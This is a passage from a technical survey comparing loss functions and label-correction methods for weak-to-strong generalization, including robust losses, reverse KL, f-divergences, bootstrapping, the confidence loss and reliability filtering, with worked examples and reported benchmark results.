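Applying this to cross-entropy leaves the average of the student's raw scores minus the raw score for the labeled class. This unhinged loss has a constant gradient with respect to the raw scores, so the effect of correctly labeled examples doesn't shrink as the student's confidence in their labels grows. Under mild conditions, it is the only convex symmetric loss.

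### Errors that the student has learned

Discounting helps when the student gives the wrong labels low probability. If errors are random, a student that has begun to learn the task usually does. But suppose a supervisor tends to answer "no" to long questions and the student has learned the same bias. The student may then give a wrong "no" a probability of 0.9, and generalized cross-entropy weights that label almost exactly as cross-entropy does. When the supervisor correctly labels a long question "yes", the student gives that label a probability of only 0.1, so the loss cuts the correct label's effect to a fifth.

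The best prediction for a group of inputs that the student can't tell apart shows the same thing. If a fraction *π* of their labels are yes, cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts *π*. Generalized cross-entropy is lowest at

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*π*/(1 − *π*)]^(1/(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 0.7, the exponent is 3.33. If the correct answer is yes and 70% of the labels are yes, the student's best prediction for yes rises from 0.70 to 0.94. If only 20% of the labels are yes, it falls from 0.20 to 0.01. The loss makes the student more confident in the majority label, whether or not that label is correct. In a yes/no task with hard labels, it never changes which answer is more probable, so any gain in accuracy must come from limited data, limited training or a limited student.

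Zhang and Sabuncu's image experiments already suggested that patterned errors are harder to handle. They trained networks from scratch and chose the stopping point on noisy validation labels, so the cross-entropy baseline also benefited from early stopping. With 40% uniform noise, generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy over this baseline from 81.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, and from 48.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. They then confused related classes, for example by swapping cats and dogs with 40% probability. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy now did better, with 80.1% against 76.7% for the robust loss. On CIFAR-100, where they moved labels to the next class in a fixed order, the robust loss still led by 47.2% to 42.7%. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the CIFAR-10 network became confident of wrong labels because the confused classes look alike.

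The comparison by Lemire Paquin and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the results also depended on the learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, their best loss, a mixture of the unhinged loss and MAE, reached 65.9% accuracy, against 47.8% for cross-entropy. With 40% class-dependent noise, none of the nine robust losses they tested beat cross-entropy's 45.5%. But when they held the learning rate constant until near the end of training instead of lowering it gradually, two of the robust losses reached about 65% under the same noise, against 49% for cross-entropy. An unsuitable training schedule may therefore explain part of a loss's apparent limits. In all these tests, however, most labels in every class were correct, which is not true wherever a weak model consistently errs.

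### Two null results with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy in weak-to-strong training and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They report this in one sentence, without figures, among several methods that failed in preliminary experiments. They acknowledge that they did not tune every method optimally, so they may have missed a small gain. Still, the result is what one would expect when the errors are ones a student can learn. Their pretrained students also trained only briefly on the text tasks, so a robust loss had less memorization of isolated errors to prevent than in a network trained from scratch for more than a hundred passes over the data.

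They also tried the opposite approach, adding random noise to the weak labels, but the students ended up no more accurate. The noise might have helped by making the supervisor harder to imitate, so that students relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. It did make the students reproduce the weak labels less well, especially early in training.

A short calculation suggests why. If the experimenter inverts a fraction *η* of soft labels at random, a label of *w* becomes, on average,

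*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*w*.

With *η* = 0.2, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a label of 0.1 becomes 0.26. Every label moves closer to 0.5 but none crosses it, so the supervisor's wrong labels stay wrong. The student needs more examples to learn these mistakes, but also to learn the task.

### Reverse KL divergence

The most direct case for a different loss in weak-to-strong training comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They replaced cross-entropy with reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them. In a yes/no task with soft weak label *w* and student prediction *p*, both probabilities of yes,

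forward KL = *w* log(*w*/*p*) + (1 − *w*) log[(1 − *w*)/(1 − *p*)]

reverse KL = *p* log(*p*/*w*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *w*)].

Forward KL equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the weak label, which the student can't change, so training with either is the same. Forward KL strongly penalizes a student for giving very little probability to an answer that has meaningful probability under the supervisor, so the student has to cover the supervisor's whole distribution. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate its probability on the supervisor's most likely answer and neglect the rest. Yao and colleagues argue that this suits a weak supervisor, whose probabilities for the less likely classes may be mostly noise.

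This argument is more convincing for tasks with many classes than for the yes/no tasks they tested it on. With two classes there is only one other answer, and for a single input both losses are lowest at *p* = *w*. The losses differ when the student treats several inputs as alike and has to compromise between their labels. Forward KL leads it to average the probabilities, and reverse KL their log-odds, log[*w*/(1 − *w*)], which grow without limit in magnitude as a label approaches 0 or 1.

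If four similar inputs have weak labels of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.99, a student trained with cross-entropy learns the average probability, 0.47, and answers no. A student trained with reverse KL learns the average log-odds, which correspond to a probability of 0.63, and answers yes. Reverse KL lets the one confident label outweigh the three less confident ones, which helps if the supervisor is usually right when it is confident and hurts if its confident labels include systematic mistakes.

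Reverse KL also gives less weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction by the student. Its gradient on the student's raw score is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in log-odds between student and label, where *p* is the student's predicted probability. If the label is 0.7 and the student predicts 0.02, the gradient has size 0.09, compared with 0.68 for cross-entropy. But if the student predicts 0.5 and the label is 0.99, reverse KL has the larger gradient, 1.15 compared with 0.49. The supervisor's confident labels therefore have more influence at the start of fine-tuning, when the student's predictions may still be near 0.5, so confident mistakes can do more harm at that stage.

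Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reverse KL. If *F* is the correct labeling, *W* the supervisor and *S* the student, then

KL(*F*, *S*) ≤ KL(*F*, *W*) − KL(*S*, *W*).

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the disagreement between the two models. If the supervisor's error is 0.50 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.40. The proof assumes that the student chooses from a convex set of functions, which is roughly the case when only its last layer is trained, and that this set contains the correct labeling. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) earlier proved a similar bound for regression under an extra assumption about the models' confidence. The guarantee for reverse KL does not compare the student with one trained on cross-entropy, so it does not establish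 that reverse KL is the better loss.

Yao and colleagues tested this on two reward-modelling datasets. In CAI-Harmless the better reply is the more harmless one, and in the part of HH-RLHF that they used it is the more helpful one. Each dataset provided 4,000 correctly labeled examples for initial fine-tuning, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. The models were the four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 family of language models from OpenAI, and four models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Within each family, every model supervised every larger one, which gives six pairs per dataset and twelve comparisons per family across the two datasets. All students trained for one pass, and accuracies are averaged over three runs.

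With GPT-2, reverse KL beat forward KL in all twelve comparisons. Reverse cross-entropy, which for soft labels is −[*p* log *w* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *w*)], matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in ten. With Pythia, the reverse losses won only seven of twelve, about what one would expect if the loss made no difference, and Yao and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. They present the accuracies as bar charts and emphasize the number of wins, which doesn't show how much of the performance gap the change of loss closed.

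Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker Pythia result to these models being more capable than GPT-2, so that they may produce less noise on the wrong classes. If so, the benefit of reverse KL would shrink as supervisors improve. In two of the twelve comparisons in each family, a student trained with a reverse loss also failed to match its supervisor. The theorem guarantees a match only under assumptions that real fine-tuning need not satisfy. Yao and colleagues caution that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, which is consistent with its tendency to favor confident labels.

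### Squared Hellinger distance and other f-divergences

KL divergence in either direction belongs to a larger family. An f-divergence measures the difference between distributions *P* and *Q* as the average, over *Q*, of *f*(*P*/*Q*), where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, compared six members of this family with cross-entropy. The most interesting of them is squared Hellinger distance:

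H² = (√*w* − √*p*)² + (√(1 − *w*) − √(1 − *p*))².

This loss never exceeds 2, however much the student and the label disagree. If the label is hard and the student gives it probability *p*, the loss is 2 − 2√*p*, which equals generalized cross-entropy with *q* = 0.5. Its derivative has magnitude 3.2 at *p* = 0.1 and 1.05 at *p* = 0.9. On hard labels, it therefore belongs to the same family as the loss that did not help Burns and colleagues, though it is a little closer to cross-entropy than the usual version with *q* = 0.7.

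The experiments again used the four GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, with 4,000 examples in each split. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for one pass, which is only 250 updates at a batch size of 16. They trained students on the supervisor's labels unchanged, and then with a random 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the labels inverted, so that a soft label of 0.9 became 0.1.

When the weak labels were left unaltered, as in ordinary weak-to-strong training, the losses performed about as well as cross-entropy. Reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) were somewhat more likely than the others to outperform it. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, was slightly worse than cross-entropy.

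The losses differed more clearly once the researchers inverted 10% to 40% of the labels. Cross-entropy lost a good deal of accuracy as the noise increased, while several other losses were nearly stable in some settings. Squared Hellinger distance was the most robust overall, sometimes beating the next-best loss by up to 3 percentage points. Yao and colleagues attribute this to its boundedness and its weaker tendency to concentrate on a single answer.

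These injected errors are random, which is the kind of error a robust loss can discount. They are also severe for such a small dataset. If a supervisor is 70% accurate, inverting 40% of its labels leaves only 54% correct, and with 4,000 examples a student has little chance to average out the errors. The results are good evidence that squared Hellinger distance helps with random noise when data are scarce, but poor evidence that it corrects a supervisor's own mistakes. The unaltered labels also contained those mistakes, and the losses performed roughly equally on them.

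When half the labels are inverted at random, the average label for any input is 0.5, so the labels contain no usable information about the answer. The percent accuracies for cross-entropy and squared Hellinger distance were as follows.

| Supervisor and student | CAI-Harmless, cross-entropy | CAI-Harmless, Hellinger | HH-RLHF, cross-entropy | HH-RLHF, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Medium | 40.4 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
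| Base, Large | 32.0 | 30.7 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Base, XL | 32.6 | 31.1 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Medium, Large | 32.1 | 28.5 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| Medium, XL | 31.5 | 26.4 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| Large, XL | 30.8 | 27.9 | 51.2 | 51.7 |

Squared Hellinger distance does worse than cross-entropy on all six CAI-Harmless pairs, by about 2.9 points on average. It does better on five of the six HH-RLHF pairs, with an average lead of 2.8 points across all six. Yao and colleagues highlight its largest lead, of more than 8 points, as a sign of resilience to extreme noise, but the CAI-Harmless results would support the opposite conclusion.

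They also write that Pearson χ² divergence, another member of the family, and Jensen–Shannon divergence consistently beat cross-entropy by at least 1% at this noise level. In their figures, χ² falls short of that margin on five of the twelve pairs and Jensen–Shannon on four, and each does worse than cross-entropy on two. Reverse KL does worse than cross-entropy on five of the six CAI-Harmless pairs, once by 10 points, which is consistent with the warning about extreme noise.

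None of these rankings is strong evidence about which loss is more robust. The classes are balanced, so a student that had learned nothing should score about 50%, yet every student on CAI-Harmless scored between 26% and 45%. Something other than the information in the labels must have pushed the students towards the wrong answer, perhaps a bias from pretraining or the particular examples that were inverted. Under these conditions, a loss can look robust because it changed the student less.

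Yao and colleagues prove that with f-divergences, as with cross-entropy, a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor does no better than the supervisor. When they added a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into the target, the advantage of squared Hellinger distance shrank. Students trained with reverse KL or Jeffreys divergence were still slightly more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy in most settings.

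## Mixing the student's own predictions into the target

A robust loss keeps the weak labels but gives less weight to those the student assigns low probability. Another approach mixes each label with the student's current prediction during training. If pretraining has taught the student more about the task than the supervisor learned, the mixture may be closer to the truth than the weak label. This approach produced the largest gain over naive training in the original weak-to-strong experiments, but the gains have been much smaller in tests on smaller open models.

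### Bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, train an image classifier on the target

(1 − *α*) × given label + *α* × current prediction.

Soft bootstrapping uses the network's full set of class probabilities as the prediction, while hard bootstrapping uses only its most likely class, with a probability of 1. The network computes new targets for every batch, so the targets can improve as it learns. A wrong label usually conflicts with the labels of similar images, and a network that has learned from those images will tend to predict a different label. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. But if *α* is too high, the network mostly learns from its own predictions, and Reed and colleagues warn of "ending up with a delusional agent".

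One experiment used handwritten digits with labels corrupted in a fixed pattern, so that a mislabeled 3, for example, always got the same wrong label. An *α* of 0.2 worked best for hard bootstrapping and 0.05 for soft. Hard bootstrapping improved accuracy a great deal over ordinary training, while soft bootstrapping improved it only slightly. On photographs of faces with subjective emotion labels, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 85.6% and hard bootstrapping 86.8%. In both experiments the network had first trained on the labels in the ordinary way, so its predictions were already somewhat accurate when they were mixed into the target.

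Later work found that a small fixed weight does little when many labels are wrong. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) replaced 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. At the end of training, accuracy was 25.3% with cross-entropy and 25.7% with hard bootstrapping at *α* = 0.2. Setting *α* for each image to the estimated probability that its label was wrong raised accuracy to 64.2%. Much of this gain came from avoiding overfitting late in training. At each method's best checkpoint, accuracy was 67.8%, 68.0% and 71.7%, and with 50% random labels all three methods peaked at 84.8%. *L2B* (2022) also points out that a weight that suits one error rate may not suit another.

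The per-image weights worked less well when the label errors followed a pattern. On Clothing1M, a set of photographs whose wrong labels mostly confuse similar garments, Arazo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network and reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for cross-entropy. The network fitted the wrong labels so easily that its losses did not reliably distinguish them from the correct ones. The same problem is likely in weak-to-strong training, which also fine-tunes a pretrained model on patterned errors.

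### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues adapted hard bootstrapping to weak-to-strong training. If *w* is the weak label, *p* the student's prediction and *s* that prediction rounded to 0 or 1, their confidence loss is

(1 − *α*) CE(*p*, *w*) + *α* CE(*p*, *s*).

Here CE(*p*, *w*) is the cross-entropy of prediction *p* against target *w*. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the sum equals ordinary cross-entropy against the single target

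(1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*.

Suppose the weak label is 0.2, meaning probably no, and the student predicts 0.7, which rounds to 1. With *α* = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so training lowers the student's prediction slightly but leaves it at yes. With *α* = 0.75, the target is 0.8, so training raises the prediction even though the weak label is no. Naive training would pull the prediction towards 0.2.

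The method raises *α* linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up, the weak labels can still change the student's answers. In the example, the target stays below 0.5 until *α* reaches 0.375, which happens 15% of the way through training if the maximum is 0.5 and 10% if it is 0.75. Once *α* is 0.5 or more, no weak label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's rounded prediction. The student may still change its answer because of what it learns from other examples, but the label for that input no longer pushes it across 0.5, so much depends on what the student predicts early in training.

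The cut-off for rounding is the median prediction in the batch, so half of them become 1. If most of the other predictions in the batch are above 0.7, the student's 0.7 becomes 0 and the target in the example falls to 0.1. Without a rule like this, a student could satisfy the second term of the loss by confidently giving every input the same answer. Arazo and colleagues saw this danger at high noise levels, where most of the training signal comes from the network's own predictions. They added a penalty for average class probabilities that differ from an even split.

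The median rule assumes that the classes are balanced, which is true here because the experimenters balanced the datasets. Naive training doesn't use this information. If a supervisor answers no too often, the rule partly corrects the bias. Burns and colleagues found that the rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but helped significantly in a few cases. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the class proportions from the supervisor's predictions. They consider the rule practical only for tasks with few classes.

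The rule also introduces errors, because a random batch is rarely split evenly between yes and no. In a batch of 32 from a balanced dataset, the number of examples whose correct answer is yes differs from 16 by 2.2 on average, so the rule would round about 7% of predictions the wrong way even if the student ranked every example correctly.

### The 2023 results

On the 22 NLP datasets, the confidence loss greatly improved generalization when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, a version of GPT-4, it raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so overfitting to the test conditions is unlikely to explain the gain.

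Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with naive training. The loss also failed to help, or made results worse, on some datasets where the two models were close in size or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Burns and colleagues got their best chess results with a different method, which they also call bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. This method helped substantially on chess, a little on the NLP tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

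The students' errors suggest that the confidence loss worked as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less often than after naive training, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by 0.15 with naive training but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

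### Variants of the loss

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence directly by penalizing the entropy of the student's prediction, which is highest when the prediction is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. Reed and colleagues had pointed out that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to such a penalty. The entropy penalty and a squared penalty for predictions near 0.5 both helped in preliminary tests with linear probes, but they generally did less well than the confidence loss in full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also got negative results on very unbalanced data and without the balancing rule.

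The gradients suggest why the entropy penalty is weaker. For a student that predicts yes, the rounded prediction pushes its raw score up by 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when the student is undecided. The entropy penalty pushes it up by *p*(1 − *p*) times the student's log-odds, which is zero when the student is undecided and never more than 0.22. A weak label of 0.2 pushes the score of any student that predicts yes down by at least 0.3. If the two terms have equal weight, the entropy penalty can slow the student's move towards no on that input but not stop it.

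A third variant multiplies the probabilities from the two models and rescales the result:

target = *wp* / [*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)].

With a weak label of 0.2, the target is 0.37 if the student predicts 0.7 and 0.83 if it predicts 0.95. The target is always closer to the supervisor's answer than the student's prediction is, so repeated training on that input alone eventually changes the student's answer to the supervisor's. In preliminary experiments, this product loss beat naive training on two NLP tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the rest of the batch, so it might suit tasks in which the model writes text. Replacing the product with a geometric mean brought no improvement, perhaps because that target matches the student's prediction only when the prediction equals the weak label, as in naive training.

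Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed an adaptive confidence loss for image models, with a separate *α* for each image. Let *a* be the student's probability for its own most likely class and *b* its probability for the supervisor's class. Their formula then simplifies to

*α* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the models agree, *α* is 0.5. If they disagree, *α* is lower, and it falls as the student becomes more confident in its own answer. This contradicts the stated aim of letting the student rely on its own prediction when it is confident. The table gives the targets under each method for a yes/no question with a weak label of 0.2, assuming the student's prediction rounds to 1.

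| Method | Target if the student predicts 0.7 | Target if the student predicts 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Confidence loss, *α* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confidence loss, *α* = 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product loss | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The adaptive loss nevertheless did slightly better than the original in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Many of their results come from students that also trained on correct labels, which is not weak-to-strong training, but they also tested five pairs of models on CIFAR-100 with students trained only on the supervisor's predictions. The supervisors averaged 70.6% accuracy, and the same student networks trained on correct labels averaged 78.5%. Students trained on the supervisor's predictions averaged 75.6% with standard knowledge distillation, the closest method to naive training (a PGR of about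 0.63), 76.1% with the confidence loss (about 0.69) and 76.4% with the adaptive version (about 0.73).

The gains were smaller for a pretrained student. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a supervisor with 80.4% accuracy trained a student whose ceiling was 83.5%. The student reached 82.3% with distillation, 82.4% with the confidence loss and 82.5% with the adaptive loss. On iNaturalist, which covers thousands of species, the same methods reached 71.6%, 71.7% and 72.0%. The adaptive loss therefore beat distillation by less than half a percentage point on both datasets.

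### Tests on open language models

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The team started with 25 datasets, mostly from the original study, and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. It trained each model for three passes over the data with LoRA, a method that updates a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. It chose the student's stopping point using weakly labeled validation data and calculated PGR from AUC instead of accuracy. For the confidence loss, it set *α* to 0.5 and the cut-off to the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

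The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 remaining datasets. A paired *t*-test of whether the average gain is above zero gave *p* = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and is less sensitive to extreme values, gave *p* = .079. Neither meets the usual threshold of .05. The number of wins looks like stronger evidence, because the confidence loss would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But counting wins ignores the size of each difference, and the two tests indicate that the confidence loss did badly enough on the other five datasets to leave its typical benefit in doubt.

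This is consistent with the large gains of 2023, which came from much larger students. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on the original charts, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. Under those assumptions, an 8-billion-parameter student would have used less than 1/50,000 of GPT-4's training compute. At that scale, the confidence loss made little difference in the original experiments too.

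None of EleutherAI's other changes to the loss or labels gave a consistent gain. These included the entropy penalty and a confidence-window loss, which trains the student only on examples where its prediction is close to 0.5, so that weak labels can't overturn answers it is already confident about. The team also had the trained student relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the process once. A fresh copy that perfectly imitated its labels would be as good as the previous student, so imitation should do less harm than it does with weak labels. However, two rounds did not consistently improve on the first student.

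*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares several of these losses on one student, Qwen-14B, supervised by either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The table gives PGR on SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), and CosmosQA (questions that require commonsense reasoning about a text). It also includes results for the reverse KL loss from the previous section.

| Supervisor and dataset | Naive | Confidence | Product | Adaptive | Reverse KL |
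|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

On average, the confidence loss raises PGR by 0.06, the product loss and reverse KL each raise it by 0.07, and the adaptive loss lowers it by 0.05. Reverse KL is the only one of the four that never falls below naive training. Results vary most with GPT-2 as supervisor. On SciQ, the confidence loss raises accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%, but on BoolQ it lowers accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, which is below the supervisor's own 64.9%.

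In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the confidence loss helped on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3% and PGR from about 0.61 to 0.68. The adaptive loss, which was meant to improve on the simpler confidence loss, reached only 67.9%. On text, the confidence loss did worse than naive training in six of seven comparisons, and the adaptive loss did worse in all seven. Most of the differences were under one percentage point, but they suggest that neither loss is a safe default for students with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

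### When the student's predictions deserve the weight

These methods work by preserving what the student already predicts, right or wrong. They add no new evidence about individual answers. If the correct answer in the earlier example is no, the weak label of 0.2 was right, and the target of 0.6 still favors the student's wrong answer.

In a yes/no task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the student is right in most disagreements if and only if it is more accurate than the supervisor overall. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 75% accurate when the warm-up ends, and they disagree on 25% of the inputs. Then the student is right and the supervisor wrong on 15% of all inputs, and the reverse is true on 10%. Keeping the student's answers is better than copying the supervisor's, but it makes the student's errors on that 10% harder to correct.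 If the student were only 65% accurate, the two percentages would be swapped, and keeping its answers would be worse than copying the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues tested how well models could answer seven NLP tasks from a prompt with five correctly labeled examples and no fine-tuning. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest became competitive with fine-tuned models on many tasks. The largest students therefore already had most of the knowledge they needed, and they also gained the most from the confidence loss. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, by contrast, naive training left Qwen-14B wrong on about a third of the questions and only one percentage point more accurate than its supervisor. Its predictions were a poor source of targets, even though it could reach 90% accuracy with correct labels.

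Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) also give a theoretical argument for confident students in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They extend the guarantee for reverse KL to students that need not meet its assumptions, by averaging over possible training runs and adding a remainder to the bound. From this they conclude that lower entropy in the student's predictions favors weak-to-strong generalization under cross-entropy. But the remainder is a product of two quantities, one of which is the student's distance from the correct answers, so the guarantee can be weak when the student is confident but wrong. Repeated self-training has a similar limit. EleutherAI expects that, after many rounds of relabelling, a student would settle on whatever function is most natural for it, even if that function has nothing to do with the task.

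In the hardest test, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The reported uncertainty on 0.046 is ±0.108, so the average gain could easily be zero, although the confidence loss did achieve some generalization on several tasks.

The warm-up probably explains this. While *α* is still low, the student can learn to repeat the answer in the prompt. By the time its own predictions carry much weight, they are mostly the supervisor's answers, and rounding them makes the student more confident in the copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues designed the test to simulate an extreme case of a future model that can predict human judgments very well. The confidence loss would help such a model only if its own answers stayed distinct from its predictions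 of what its supervisors would say.

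## Filtering and weighting labels by reliability

Another way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to work out which labels are probably wrong and train less on them. A method of this kind gives every weak label a reliability score *r* and trains the student on the weighted loss

*r*₁ CE(*p*₁, *w*₁) + *r*₂ CE(*p*₂, *w*₂) + …

where *p*ᵢ is the student's prediction on example *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weak label. In weighting, *r* can take any value from 0 to 1. In filtering, it is 1 for labels that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which therefore drop out of training.

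The easiest reliability score to compute is the supervisor's own confidence. Other methods check whether a label agrees with the labels of similar inputs, judging similarity by the student's internal representations. If correct answers exist for a related task, one can use them to train a separate predictor of the supervisor's mistakes. Small-loss selection uses the student's training loss as the score.

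Filtering discards correct labels along with wrong ones, because no reliability score is perfect. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 examples with 70% accuracy, and the labels in the highest-scoring half are 90% correct. Keeping only that half removes 250 of the 300 wrong labels, but also 250 of the 700 correct ones. Most of the removed examples will be hard, since those are the ones a weak model gets wrong or is unsure about. In the earlier example of a supervisor that mislabels every long input, a perfect filter would remove all the long inputs. The student would no longer learn the mistake, but it would have to answer long questions using only pretraining and what it learned from short ones.

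### The supervisor's confidence

Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Their supervisors were usually well calibrated, so about 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 were correct. But on both the NLP tasks and chess, the filter helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

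One reason may be that uncertain soft labels already have less effect on the student, so removing them changes little except the amount of data. But this can't explain the chess result, because the chess data uses hard labels. A likelier explanation there is that filtering removed at least 80% of the examples, most of them difficult.

Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of losing hard examples by training models only on easy examples with correct labels. Chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which reflect how difficult human players find them. Models trained on puzzles below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 did well on the test set as a whole, and often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. For the NLP tasks, the researchers rated an example's difficulty by the size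 of the smallest model that reliably answered it. With the number of training examples held constant, accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models often did well after training on easy ones. A filter that keeps only easy examples can therefore limit a student's accuracy even if every remaining label is correct.

A supervisor's stated probability is not the only measure of its confidence. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* measures how consistently the supervisor answers different versions of a question. For multiple-choice tasks, the versions list the options in different orders. For mathematics problems, GPT-4o rewrites the question. If a fraction *f*ₖ of the answers are answer *k*, the uncertainty score is the entropy

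−Σ *f*ₖ log *f*ₖ,

which is zero if all the answers agree. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. A weighting version keeps every question and gives answer *k* the weight

exp(*f*ₖ/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ/0.2).

If the supervisor answers "5%" twice, "10%" twice and "2%" once, each "5%" or "10%" gets a weight of 0.42 and the "2%" gets 0.16. If all five answers agree, each gets a weight of 1.

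Filtering helped mainly where naive training had made the student worse than its supervisor. The experiments covered four pairs of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four datasets. The fairest comparison used filtered and naive training sets of the same size. In that comparison, filtering raised accuracy on ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, by an average of 14.6 percentage points, but naive training had left students there 6 to 23 points below their supervisors. On the other three datasets, which cover commonsense inference, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, the average gain was 0.9 points.

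### Restoring the hard questions

One remedy for the loss of hard examples is to have the student answer them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first filter the weak labels by consistency. The supervisor produces ten step-by-step solutions to each mathematics problem, and the most common final answer becomes the weak label. The label's confidence is the share of the ten solutions that reach that answer. The student trains on the problems whose label confidence exceeds a threshold.

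In the second stage, this student solves each discarded problem ten times, and the researchers use the same kind of filter to select its more consistent answers. They then train a fresh copy of the strong model on both filtered sets. The student should be able to solve some problems that were too hard for its supervisor, so the combined set can be more accurate than the original labels without being limited to easy problems.

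The supervisors were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were the base models Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The table shows first-stage accuracy at each confidence threshold on 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training labels | Llama 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All weak labels (naive) | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| Confidence threshold 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
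| Threshold 40% | 29.8% | 19.6% |
| Threshold 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| Threshold 60% | 31.4% | 15.8% |
| Threshold 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| Threshold 80% | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| Threshold 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| Threshold 100% | 22.6% | Not reported |
| Correct labels | 33.2% | 19.6% |

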